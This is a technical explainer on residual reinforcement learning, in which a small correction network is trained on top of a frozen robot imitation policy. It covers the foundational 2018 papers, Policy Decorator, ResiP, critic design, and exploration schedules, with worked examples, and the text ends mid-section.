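# Residual reinforcement learning on top of a frozen robot policy

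## What a residual policy is and where the idea came from

Residual reinforcement learning improves an existing robot controller, called the base policy, without altering it. A second and usually much smaller network, the residual policy, receives the same sensor readings and outputs a correction, and the robot executes the sum of the two policies' outputs. The residual policy learns its corrections by trial and error. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues) and *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues) independently proposed the method in December 2018, mainly for hand-written controllers. Researchers now apply it to large neural networks that imitate human demonstrations.

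Part of the method's appeal is that a robot with a small correction is expected to behave much as it did before. The robot's behavioural departure is the difference between what it does with the correction and what it would have done without it. This can be measured on single actions, on the whole path the robot takes, or on the outcome. A cap on the size of the correction keeps single actions close to those of the base policy, but its effect on paths and outcomes is much less obvious.

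### Rewards, critics and imitation

At each time step a robot is in some state, which may be a list of numbers or a set of camera images, and takes an action. In one of the simulated tasks of Silver and colleagues, where an arm pushes a block across a table, the state consists of 25 numbers (positions, velocities and rotations of the gripper and the block) and the action of four, three for the movement of the gripper and one for its fingers. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The task also defines a reward. Here it is 1 when the block lies within a small radius of the target and 0 otherwise, which makes it a sparse reward: it signals success and gives nothing for partial progress. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

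$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Most residual methods use two networks to do this. The actor is the policy that training adjusts. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and obeys the policy from then on. Its training rests on the Bellman equation,

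$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\big],$$

by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state $s'$ comes next. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates higher. With a sparse reward and a long task this can fail at the first hurdle. An arm that starts with random movements may never touch the block, so every reward is zero and the critic has nothing by which to tell one action from another.

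Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by training a network to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Many current systems do this with a diffusion or flow policy, which produces an action by gradually transforming random noise and can therefore represent several distinct ways of doing a task. In practice it may not, since Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found little such variety in the diffusion policies they trained for *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* Almost all leading robot policies also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes wholly or partly before it runs the network again. The largest of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions and can have billions of parameters.

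### How small errors grow

A cloned policy never matches its demonstrations perfectly. If the gripper moves 11 mm instead of 10, the next camera image differs slightly from those in the demonstrations, the network's next action is a little less reliable, and the image after that differs even more. This process is called compounding error. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes it and adds that a small error in the action can cause a disproportionately large change in the next state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced an early remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right actions for the states that the learner itself reaches, so it works only while an expert is available.

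How quickly an imitator's loss grows with task length depends on the setting. In the classical analysis, the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, so it makes about $\varepsilon H$ mistakes, and each mistake can lose the reward from all remaining steps. The total loss is then of order $\varepsilon H^2$, so doubling the task length can quadruple the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

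For continuous actions, which most robots use, the worst case is much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in execution can exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth. These are constructed worst cases, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid them. In the paper's simulations, diffusion policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Lazzati and colleagues confirmed that chunking reduces compounding error, but they could often get the same benefit from a policy that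 chooses each action using an observation from several steps earlier.

Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), whose *Policy Decorator* method refines imitation policies with residuals, argue that a trajectory that ends far off course may have needed only a slight adjustment early on, and that a small network can supply it. This is plausible for a gripper that arrives 3 mm to the left of a hole but less so for a robot that reaches for the wrong object, so they assume a base policy that already makes progress on the task. A small correction can also lead to a large deviation, for the same reason that a small error in an action can.

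### The sum, and why the base stays frozen

The basic equation is

$$a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s_t).$$

The left side is the executed action, which is the command the robot receives. If the base policy commands 10 mm forward and the residual policy outputs 2 mm left, the gripper moves 10 mm forward and 2 mm left. Neither of the 2018 equations limits the size of the correction, but many later versions add a limit, $\alpha$, which is the largest correction allowed in each action dimension at each step.

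Only $\pi_{\text{res}}$ has trainable parameters, $\theta$. When training asks how the executed action changes with $\theta$, the base term drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \pi_{\text{res}}(s).$$

The base policy can therefore be anything that turns a state into an action, including a list of if-then rules. Silver and colleagues treat the base policy as part of the environment. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, then a fixed base policy turns the original task into a new one with transition probabilities $T(s, \pi_{\text{base}}(s)+a, s')$. The residual policy is an ordinary policy in this new task, and when it outputs $a = 0$, the robot takes the base policy's action unchanged.

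This matters because several kinds of imitation policy are hard to train further by reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues list some of the obstacles. Behavior Transformer, a network that first picks a cluster of similar actions and then an offset within it, forms its clusters with a procedure that gradients cannot pass through. Designs that look up the nearest stored example have the same problem. The standard training of a diffusion policy needs the correct action as its target, but reinforcement learning supplies only a reward, though researchers have since found ways to fine-tune some diffusion policies by reward. Large models are also hard to train this way because learning from sparse rewards takes many updates, and each update of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation.

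Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, add that freezing the base avoids instability and forgetting. Forgetting means that training on a new task overwrites what a network could do before. It is a real danger for VLAs, but recent experiments show that it depends heavily on how they are trained. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained two VLAs by imitation on one task after another. Without any old data, success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average. With a sample of old data mixed in, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains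 a small set of additions to them. On one group of simulated tasks, the model lost 0.3 points on what it had learned earlier. It lost 40.9 points when they trained all the weights, and 78.7 when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

Careful fine-tuning can largely prevent forgetting, which weakens it as an argument for residual policies. LoRA's additions can also be removed, as a residual policy can. But a residual policy's correction is in the units of the action, such as millimetres or degrees, so an engineer can read it and cap it. Freezing the base also guarantees that the original policy is still there when someone switches the correction off. While the correction is on, though, the robot may well fail at something the base policy alone would have managed.

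### Two papers of December 2018

Silver and colleagues worked in simulation, on six manipulation tasks. For five of them, they wrote a base controller by hand or built one on a planner, then gave it a job it could not do well. One controller pushed a block almost perfectly, but when they cut the block's friction to about a fifth of its original value, it often shoved the block off the table. They compared the residual policy with the controller alone and with reinforcement learning from scratch. The success rates in the table are approximate.

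| Task | Weakness of the base controller | Base alone | With residual | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Coarse planning with six possible movements | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, more slowly |
| Push a slippery block | Tuned for higher friction | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick up and place a block | Movements too strong, so the arm oscillates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, with about ten times the data |
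| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Written for exact positions | 0.15 | 0.8 | Almost none |
| Drag varied objects with a hook over bumps | Written for a cube on a bare table | 0.55 | Just under 0.8 | Almost none |

In the sixth task, the base was a planner that used a learned model of the environment, so no human knowledge of the task went into it. The residual improved on this planner too.

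The two hook tasks are the strongest evidence for the residual, because learning from scratch failed on them. On the other three tasks, learning from scratch reached the same performance, and the residual mainly saved time. To test whether the controller helped simply by leading the robot to the reward now and then, Silver and colleagues also trained a separate policy from scratch that used the controller only for exploratory actions. This policy generally did better than one trained without the controller and worse than the residual. On the noisy hook task, it began to succeed only after five million steps. Better exploration therefore explains part of the advantage, and Silver and colleagues suggest that correcting a controller is also easier than replacing it.

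They set the last layer of the residual network to zero, so that training began with exactly the base controller's behaviour. They wanted a method that would never make a good controller worse, but success still dropped early in training before it recovered, because the critic started out with poor estimates and the actor followed them. Training the critic alone for a while beforehand did not remove the dip. The corrections could also be large, since the residual's output could range over the whole action space. On the bumpy table, the corrected robot appeared to lift the hook over obstacles and swing it round at a wider angle than the controller's program specified.

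Johannink and colleagues trained on a physical robot, a Sawyer arm with seven joints. The arm had to insert a block between two others standing on a table without knocking them over. They divided the reward into a part that depends on the robot, such as how near the gripper is to its goal, and a part that depends on the objects, such as whether the blocks stay upright. Conventional control handles the first part well. The second involves contact and friction, which are hard to model, so they left it to learning. Their reward was dense, with a penalty at every step for distance from the goal and for tilting the blocks, so the experiment gives little evidence about sparse rewards.

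The hand-designed controller and the residual version both succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when the standing blocks were neatly aligned. When the experimenters turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the residual version in 15 of 20. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be luck. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the robot, and the network learned to nudge the blocks gently into place, which is very difficult to program by hand. Reinforcement learning without the controller was slower and ended with worse performance. It also moved the arm through a wider range of states during training, which can be dangerous on real hardware.

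### From written rules to learned habits

Work on factory tasks soon followed the same pattern. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019), a simple hand-engineered controller moved a connector along a rough path towards its socket, and a residual policy learned the fine adjustments. With the socket's assumed position off by up to a millimetre, the two together succeeded in 16 of 25 trials on the hardest connector, significantly more often than the controller alone.

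The base policy can also be learned instead of hand-written. In one experiment, Johannink and colleagues started from a policy learned in simulation, and the real robot solved a simplified version of the block task in under a thousand steps. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learned the base policy from demonstrations and trained the residual from camera images and sparse rewards. Diffusion policies and VLAs came next and are now the usual base policies.

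The equation stayed the same, but the kind of base policy it preserves changed. The block-pushing controller of Silver and colleagues consists of four rules, which the robot checks in order. If the block is at the target, the robot does nothing. If the block is between the gripper and the target, it moves the gripper towards the target. If the gripper is above the spot from which to push, it lowers the gripper. Otherwise, it moves the gripper above that spot. A person can read these rules, predict that a slippery block will slide too far, and identify which rule a given correction has overridden. Some conventional controllers also have a mathematical guarantee. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed one makes the robot's own positioning errors shrink exponentially, but only if the learned part is ignored, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the sum of the controller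 and the learned part.

An imitation policy learns behaviours from demonstrations, including some that nobody intended. It has no rules and usually no guarantee, and a reader cannot identify those behaviours from its parameters. To find out how much of that behaviour survives a correction, someone has to run the robot with and without the correction from the same starting points and compare the results.

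## How the base action and the correction are combined and trained

Adding the correction to the base action is simple, but learning the correction is harder. Training has to use a success at the end of a task to improve the corrections at every earlier step, while keeping them small enough that the robot still sometimes succeeds. Policy Decorator (Yuan et al.) does this with few parts and is a good reference design.

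### One control step

The robot's sensors deliver an observation $s$, and the frozen base policy maps it to a base action $b$. The residual network maps the same observation to a mean and a spread for each action dimension. These define a normal distribution, from which the program draws a random number $u$, so the robot tries out different corrections. Since $u$ can take any value, the function tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying by the size limit $\alpha$ gives the correction $c$, and the robot executes $a$:

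$$c = \alpha \tanh(u), \qquad a = \mathrm{clip}(b + c).$$

The program adds the correction to the base action and clips the sum to the range of commands the robot accepts. Yuan and colleagues describe only the sum, but a robot with a fixed command range needs clipping or a similar step. If the base policy is stochastic too, as a diffusion policy is, the program samples from each policy separately and adds the two samples.

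Suppose an action has three dimensions, each running from −1 to 1, and one unit stands for 20 mm of movement. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a single step might look like this:

| | Forward | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base action $b$ | 0.500 | −0.200 | 0.950 |
| Random sample $u$ | 0.55 | −1.20 | 1.50 |
| $\tanh(u)$ | 0.501 | −0.834 | 0.905 |
| Correction $c$ | 0.050 | −0.083 | 0.091 |
| Sum $b + c$ | 0.550 | −0.283 | 1.041 |
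| Executed action $a$ | 0.550 | −0.283 | 1.000 |

The base policy alone would have moved the gripper 10 mm forward, 4 mm to the right and 19 mm up. With the correction, the robot moves it 11 mm forward, 5.7 mm to the right and 20 mm up. The upward correction was 1.8 mm, but the clip removed 0.8 mm of it. However large $u$ was, it could not have shifted any entry by more than 2 mm.

### One training update

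After each step, the program saves what happened in a replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which the learner draws its training data. Policy Decorator learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which means that it can learn from transitions that earlier versions of the residual policy produced. SAC trains two critics. For each stored transition it computes a target value from the Bellman equation,

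$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\Big[\min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s', b' + c') - \beta \log \pi_{\text{res}}(c' \mid s')\Big],$$

and adjusts both critics so that their estimates for the executed action move towards $y$. Here $r$ is the reward, and $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. The bars mark slowly changing copies of the critics, which keep the target steady. Taking the smaller of the two estimates counteracts the tendency of critics to overrate actions. The term with $\beta$ rewards randomness, so that the residual policy does not settle on one correction too early.

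The next action in this formula is also the sum of a base action $b'$ and a newly sampled correction $c'$, so the critics estimate how well the robot will do if it keeps using both policies together.

With a sparse reward, almost every transition has $r = 0$. Suppose the copies of the critics give the next action values of 0.62 and 0.58, and $\gamma$ is 0.97, a value that Yuan and colleagues used. Without the randomness term, the target is $\gamma$ times the lower value, 0.97 × 0.58, or about 0.56. A critic that currently estimates 0.50 will move up a little. When a step completes the task, the target is 1, and later updates carry this value back to earlier steps. Each step back multiplies it by 0.97, so a success 100 steps ahead is worth only about 0.05.

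The update of the residual policy then follows the slope of the critic:

$$\frac{\partial Q(s, b+c)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \cdot \alpha\big(1 - \tanh^2(u)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor comes from squeezing and scaling the correction. In the worked step it is 0.075 for the forward direction and 0.018 for the upward one, because the upward correction is already close to its limit. The same slope in the critic therefore has about four times less effect on it. (SAC subtracts its randomness term here as well.)

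In pseudocode, with the clip applied wherever the program forms a sum:

```
s = first observation;  b = base(s)
repeat:
    u = sample from the residual policy at s
    a = clip(b + α * tanh(u))
    execute a;  observe r, s', done
    b' = base(s')
    save (s, b, a, r, s', b', done) in the replay buffer

    when an update is due:
        draw a random batch from the replay buffer
        c' = α * tanh(new sample from the residual policy at s')
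        y  = r + γ * (1 - done) * (smaller target-critic value of
                                   (s', clip(b' + c')) - randomness term)
        move both critics' estimates for (s, a) towards y
        c  = α * tanh(new sample from the residual policy at s)
        change the residual policy to raise the critics' value of
                                   (s, clip(b + c)), plus randomness
        move the target critics slightly towards the critics

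    s, b = s', b'     (or start a new episode if done)
```

Since the base policy never changes, the program can save the base actions and reuse them in training. On one task, five million steps of training took Yuan and colleagues 7 hours 23 minutes with a residual policy and 33 hours 52 minutes when they fine-tuned the base policy. Their residual policy starts learning after 8,000 steps, with one update on a batch of 1,024 transitions for every four robot steps. Early in training, the robot uses the base action without the correction on most steps.

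### Eight tasks and two base policies

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four from Adroit, in which a robot hand with 24 joints handles objects. The base policies were Behavior Transformer and Diffusion Policy, a widely used design that predicts chunks of actions. The table gives the success rates of Behavior Transformer before any correction.

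| Task | What the robot must do | Demonstrations | Action dimensions | Base alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cube | Place one cube on another | 1,000, from a planner | 4 | 71% |
| Insert peg | Fit a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance | 1,000, from a planner | 7 | 15% |
| Turn faucet | Open four faucets absent from the demonstrations | 1,000, from a model-based controller | 7 | 41% |
| Push chair | Push three unfamiliar swivel chairs to a target, using two arms | 1,000, from a reinforcement learning policy | 20 | 18% |
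| Door | Undo a stiff latch and open the door | 25, from people | 28 | 78% |
| Pen | Turn a pen to a given orientation | 25, from people | 24 | 65% |
| Hammer | Pick up a hammer and drive in a nail | 25, from people | 26 | 23% |
| Relocate | Carry a ball to a target | 25, from people | 30 | 20% |

The residual policy raised both base policies to near-perfect success on all the tasks where the robot received exact positions, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. These results exclude Diffusion Policy on cube stacking and door opening because it already succeeded more than 99% of the time at both. The method also worked well from camera images on the four tasks tested.

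The results required some tuning of $\alpha$, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.3 across the tasks with exact positions. Although the paper's title mentions large policy models, the two base policies had only about one million and four million parameters. The experiments therefore show that the method works on complicated architectures, but they provide little evidence about whether it works on VLAs a thousand times larger.

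### Why fine-tuning failed

Most of the alternatives did badly. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Behavior Transformer with plain SAC and with three methods that reuse the demonstrations. RLPD mixes the demonstrations into every training batch, ROT adds rewards for similarity to them, and Cal-QL pretrains the critic on them. RLPD and Cal-QL improved the base policy on a few Adroit tasks but failed completely on ManiSkill.

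The first cause they give is that the critic starts with random parameters. To demonstrate this, they used such a critic to update a base policy that stacked the cubes correctly. After 100 updates, the robot still grasped the cube but could not place it precisely. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube and no longer reached the reward, so it could not relearn what it had lost. Training the critic alone beforehand made matters worse, because the weight on randomness grew out of control and the critic's error exploded. Pretraining the critic with Cal-QL did not help either, because the demonstrations contain only successes and the critic had no failures to learn from.

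Task length was the other cause. No fine-tuning method ever succeeded at the full faucet task. When the original base policy carried out the first 100 steps of each episode and a copy was fine-tuned on the rest, success improved substantially, and with 120 steps it reached 100%.

Policy Decorator's critic also starts out random, but it can do less damage because a bad gradient changes only a small correction, and the base policy still succeeds some of the time. Freezing the base policy is not enough on its own to prevent such damage. A residual policy with no size limit and no gradual introduction improved Diffusion Policy on three of six tasks and did poorly with Behavior Transformer. Its corrections often grew larger than the base actions. JSRL, the best of the alternatives, has the base policy start each episode and a new policy take over at an earlier point as training continues. It beat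 the base policy in about half the cases, but it ends with an entirely new policy, so it has no mechanism for preserving the original behaviour.

These failures do not rule out fine-tuning. To save time, Yuan and colleagues left out parts of RLPD that help it learn from less data, and they replaced Cal-QL's own online algorithm with SAC. With its original settings, Cal-QL matched its published results, although it became unstable in longer runs. For Diffusion Policy, DIPO was the only fine-tuning method they tried on every task, and it never succeeded. A newer method, DPPO, fine-tunes diffusion policies successfully. On a task in which two arms hand over an object, Policy Decorator passed 80% success after about 4 million steps, while DPPO took about 16 million according to its published curve. However, Policy Decorator's episodes ended as soon as the robot succeeded and DPPO's did not, which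 may account for part of the gap.

### What each network receives

In Policy Decorator, the residual policy receives only the observation. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding the base action to its input, but this usually gave worse results. By contrast, the residual policy in *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) receives both the base action and the camera images. It is trained on a physical arm while a person stands by to take over. The residual policy in *Touch begins where vision ends* (Zhao, Haldar and colleagues, 2025), which is used to insert plugs and keys with the help of a touch sensor, also receives the base action.

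There is a good argument for including it. If $a^*$ is the best action in some situation, then the ideal correction is

$$c^* = a^* - b,$$

which depends on $b$. Iavorskaia and colleagues use this formula directly. When the operator takes over, they subtract the base action from the operator's action and train the residual policy to output the difference. A deterministic base policy that acts on the current observation adds nothing to the argument, since the observation already determines $b$ and the residual network can learn the connection. A diffusion policy may produce different actions from the same observation, for instance by going left around an obstacle on one occasion and right on another. A residual policy that does not receive $b$ then has to find one correction that suits both.

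It is unclear why the extra input usually hurt performance in Policy Decorator. It can add up to 30 numbers that the network must learn to use or ignore, which may slow learning when the observation is already informative. Zhao and colleagues tested the value of touch and artificial backgrounds but not of this input, so their success does not show whether the input helps.

Designers also have to choose whether the critic receives the sum of the two actions, both actions separately, or the correction alone. Yuan and colleagues got the best results with the sum, and Iavorskaia and colleagues use it too. The robot's surroundings respond only to the executed action, which is the sum. A base action of 0.50 with a correction of 0.05 therefore has the same immediate effect as a base action of 0.53 with a correction of 0.02, and a critic that receives the sum automatically gives both the same value.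 A critic that receives the two actions separately has to learn this equivalence from data. A critic that receives only the correction cannot distinguish a move of 0.55 from a move of −0.45 if the correction is 0.05 in both, unless it can infer the base action from the observation.

Zhao and colleagues give the critic the base action and the correction separately. If the two were summed, a small correction might barely change the critic's input. Their robot learned from 32 demonstrations and 45 minutes of practice per task. On four precise tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and swiping a card, the base policy succeeded in 21 of 40 trials and the corrected policy in 37. Their reward included the distance to the goal as well as success, which makes the critic easier to train than in Policy Decorator. Both kinds of critic can evidently work, but the sum worked better with sparse rewards and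 SAC in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

### Correcting an action chunk one step at a time

The case for giving the residual policy the base action is strongest when the base policy predicts chunks of actions. In *From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024), the ResiP method uses a diffusion policy as its base. This policy predicts 32 actions at a time, and the robot executes the first eight. At ten actions per second, the base policy runs open loop, meaning without using new observations, for 0.8 seconds. If a table leg catches on the rim of its hole during the second action, the remaining six still push it down.

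Giving up chunks is no solution. When Ankile and colleagues trained a simple network to predict one action at a time, it never succeeded at inserting and screwing in a table leg, and the same kind of network with chunks succeeded in 45% of attempts. They therefore kept the chunks and added a residual policy that runs at every step:

$$a_{t+i} = b_{t+i}(s_t) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s_{t+i}, b_{t+i}), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 7.$$

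The base policy computes the base action from the observation at time $t$, when it last ran. The residual policy computes the correction from the observation at time $t+i$, which is up to seven steps newer. It also receives the next planned action as an input, because it could not infer that action from the newer observation alone. In the table leg example, the residual policy can detect that the leg has caught, cancel most of the downward push and shift the leg sideways.

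Ankile and colleagues trained the residual policy with PPO. PPO's critic estimates the value of states instead of actions, so they did not have to choose which action to give it. As an on-policy algorithm, PPO learns only from fresh data and discards it after each round of updates, so it needs a lot of data. They ran 1,024 copies of the simulation in parallel, for up to 500 million steps, and gave the residual policy the exact position of every part. The reward was 1 whenever two parts came together correctly and 0 otherwise.

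Training started from 50 demonstrations per task. Success was measured over 1,024 attempts, using the best version of the policy from each training run. The parts started within 1.5 cm of their usual positions in the easier setting and within 5 cm in the harder one.

| Task | Base, easier | With residual, easier | Base, harder | With residual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach one table leg | 54% | 98% | 26% | 76% |
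| Assemble a round table | 12% | 94% | 4% | 77% |
| Assemble a lamp | 7% | 97% | 2% | 70% |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 26% | 88% | – | – |
| Insert a peg with 0.2 mm of clearance | 5% | 99% | – | – |
| Insert a plate with two arms | 33% | 93% | – | – |

More demonstrations did not close the gap with ResiP. A diffusion policy trained on 100,000 demonstrations from the trained ResiP policy attached the table leg in about 80% of attempts. A policy trained using DAgger, with ResiP as the expert, succeeded in about 90%. Both policies still executed actions in chunks.

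To test how much the frequency of correction matters, Ankile and colleagues trained a second residual policy that corrects a whole chunk of actions at once. On the table leg, its success rate levelled off at 92%, against 98% for the policy that corrects every step. It needed about 250 million steps to reach 85%, while the every-step policy needed about 75 million. Slower reactions may not explain all of this difference, because correcting a whole chunk also means choosing many more numbers at once, which is harder to learn. They got better evidence from a test in which they applied random forces to 1% of the parts across the simulations at every step, which they had not done in training. Success fell from 98% to 86% with corrections at every step, from 92% to 73% with corrections by the chunk, and from 52% to 32% with the base policy alone.

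ResiP multiplies the residual network's output by 0.1. Unlike $\alpha$, this factor doesn't limit the size of the correction, because ResiP has no tanh to bound the output. The actions are target positions, scaled so that the demonstrations span −1 to 1. If the demonstrations cover 40 cm in some direction, an output of 1 shifts the target by 2 cm, and an output of 3 shifts it by 6 cm. Scales from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar success rates on the table leg when the initial random variation in millimetres stayed the same.

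The residual policy mostly learned fine adjustments. The base policy often pressed the leg down before it was aligned with the hole, which twisted the leg in the gripper into a position absent from the demonstrations. The residual policy delayed the push until the leg was aligned. For the round table in the harder setting, Ankile and colleagues classified the failures in a sample of 75 attempts by hand. Imprecise handling of the leg caused 40% of the base policy's failures and none of the corrected policy's. Parts out of the base policy's reach accounted for a larger share of failures after correction, and small corrections help little with those.

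Although the residual policy was designed to make local corrections, it also produced a new way of doing the task. In the demonstrations, the robot always grasped the foot of the table from above its centre. When the centre was out of reach, the corrected robot grasped the foot from the side.

The type of base policy also mattered. ResiP worked about as well on ACT, a chunked transformer, as on the diffusion policy, but not on the simple chunked network. That network started with a success rate close to the diffusion policy's, but success dropped sharply once the residual policy began to add random variation. Success recovered in the easier setting, but in the harder one it fell to zero and learning collapsed. Policy Decorator, which puts a hard limit on its corrections and introduces them gradually, did improve a simple network on the faucet task.

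The residual policy needs the exact positions of the parts, which are not available on a physical robot, so Ankile and colleagues did not deploy it directly. They used distillation, training a new diffusion policy to imitate trajectories from the corrected policy, with realistic images in place of exact positions. Together with 40 real demonstrations, these trajectories raised success at attaching the table leg from 5 of 20 attempts to 11 of 20. The new policy outputs actions in chunks again, so it loses the step-by-step correction that made the corrected policy reliable. In simulation, a distilled policy of this kind succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the corrected policy. A distilled policy that received exact positions did about as badly, so the drop comes from the imitation rather than the use of images.

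## How a residual policy explores

A residual policy has to try out corrections before it can learn which ones help. With a sparse reward, it learns nothing unless the robot still succeeds sometimes. The peg-insertion task in the Policy Decorator experiments has only 3 mm of clearance, so small errors can cause failure, and each episode lasts at most 200 steps. At Behavior Transformer's success rate of 15%, the robot earns a reward about once every seven episodes, or every 1,300 steps. If random corrections lowered the success rate to 0.1%, it would earn one about every 1,000 episodes, or 200,000 steps.

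### How random corrections remove the reward

For a rough idea of the distances involved, take the earlier example in which one unit of action stands for 20 mm. Suppose that an untrained residual policy draws $u$ from a standard normal distribution at every step. Then $\tanh(u)$ has a standard deviation of about 0.63. If corrections can span the whole action range ($\alpha = 1$), a typical one moves the gripper about 13 mm in each direction, four times the clearance. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it moves the gripper only 1.3 mm, but the errors add up. If they are independent and the base policy does nothing about them, their sum after 200 steps has a standard deviation of

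$$1.3 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 18 \text{ mm}.$$

A good base policy steers the displaced gripper back, so the real drift is smaller. But a cloned policy does this reliably only near the states in its demonstrations, and random corrections push the robot away from those states.

In a presentation of their method, Yuan and colleagues compared the base policy alone with the same policy plus random corrections, and reported "virtually no successes" with the corrections. Once the successes stop, the critic's targets contain no reward. SAC then has only its entropy term, which rewards randomness, to maximise, so the corrections stay random.

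Yuan and colleagues investigated why unrestricted residual learning fails by running it with the same settings as Policy Decorator but without the controls on exploration. They attribute the failure partly to random corrections early in training, which carry the robot so far from the base policy's trajectory that it never reaches the reward. They also attribute it to later corrections, which become larger than the base actions and destroy the behaviour they were supposed to refine. They suspect that unrestricted learning worked better with Diffusion Policy than with Behavior Transformer because a stronger and more robust base policy succeeds by chance more often despite the noise.

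Experiments on cube stacking and chair pushing also tested every combination of the method's components. With neither a size limit on the correction nor its gradual introduction, the residual policy did not improve the base policy enough. The size limit was essential, and introducing the correction gradually made learning faster still. These results fit the paper's diagnosis, although the experiments measured success rates and not how far the trajectories had moved.

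A robot that stops getting reward sometimes finds it again. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) trained an unrestricted residual policy that used camera images to move a can from one table to another. Its success rate fell to zero soon after learning began but later recovered. This may be because moving a can allows more error than fitting a peg with 3 mm to spare.

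Silver and colleagues started the corrections at zero as a simple precaution. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) does the same to keep exploration within the range of behaviour where the base policy succeeds. Ma and colleagues also note that a freshly initialised residual policy outputs values near zero and barely disturbs the base policy. These reports may not contradict the experience of Yuan and colleagues, because setting the output layer to zero makes only the average correction zero. A stochastic residual policy still adds noise around that average, in an amount that depends on its spread and on $\alpha$. The harm also depends on the task. When Ma and colleagues added exploration to the first round of data collection, success fell by different amounts on different tasks.

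### Introducing the correction gradually

Policy Decorator limits the early damage by leaving out most of the corrections at first. At training step $t$, the program applies the correction with probability

$$\varepsilon(t) = \min\left(\frac{t}{H},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise executes the base action alone. Here $H$ counts steps of training, not steps of a task. The probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and from step $H$ onwards the robot always uses the correction.

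Under Yuan and colleagues' formula, the program makes a new random draw at each step to decide whether to apply the correction. Even a small $\varepsilon$ therefore affects most episodes, because the chance that a 200-step episode runs without any correction is $(1-\varepsilon)^{200}$. The last column of the table shows when training reaches each value of $\varepsilon$ in the peg task with Behavior Transformer, where $H$ was 8 million.

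| $\varepsilon$ | Average number of corrected steps per episode | Episodes with no correction | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 82% | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 13% | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.004% | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | Practically none | 800,000 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot follows the base policy on 99% of steps, but only about 13% of episodes run entirely uncorrected. If the program made one draw per episode instead of one per step, 99% of episodes would run uncorrected. Policy Decorator's code may fall between these two cases, because Dodeja and colleagues found that its residual policy outputs corrections for several consecutive actions at once. If one draw covers four actions, the number Diffusion Policy executes at a time in these experiments, a 200-step episode has 50 draws, and 61% of episodes run uncorrected.

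The schedule cannot work mainly by keeping whole episodes free of corrections, because the method succeeded with Behavior Transformer on four robot-hand tasks where almost every episode contained corrections by the time learning started. On those tasks $H$ was 100,000, so $\varepsilon$ had already reached 0.08 when learning started at step 8,000. A random draw at every step decides whether to apply a correction, so even at that probability almost no episode goes without one.

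What the schedule does is spread the corrections thinly, which reduces the drift. If each correction is independent, averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the total displacement after $n$ steps has a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon n}.$$

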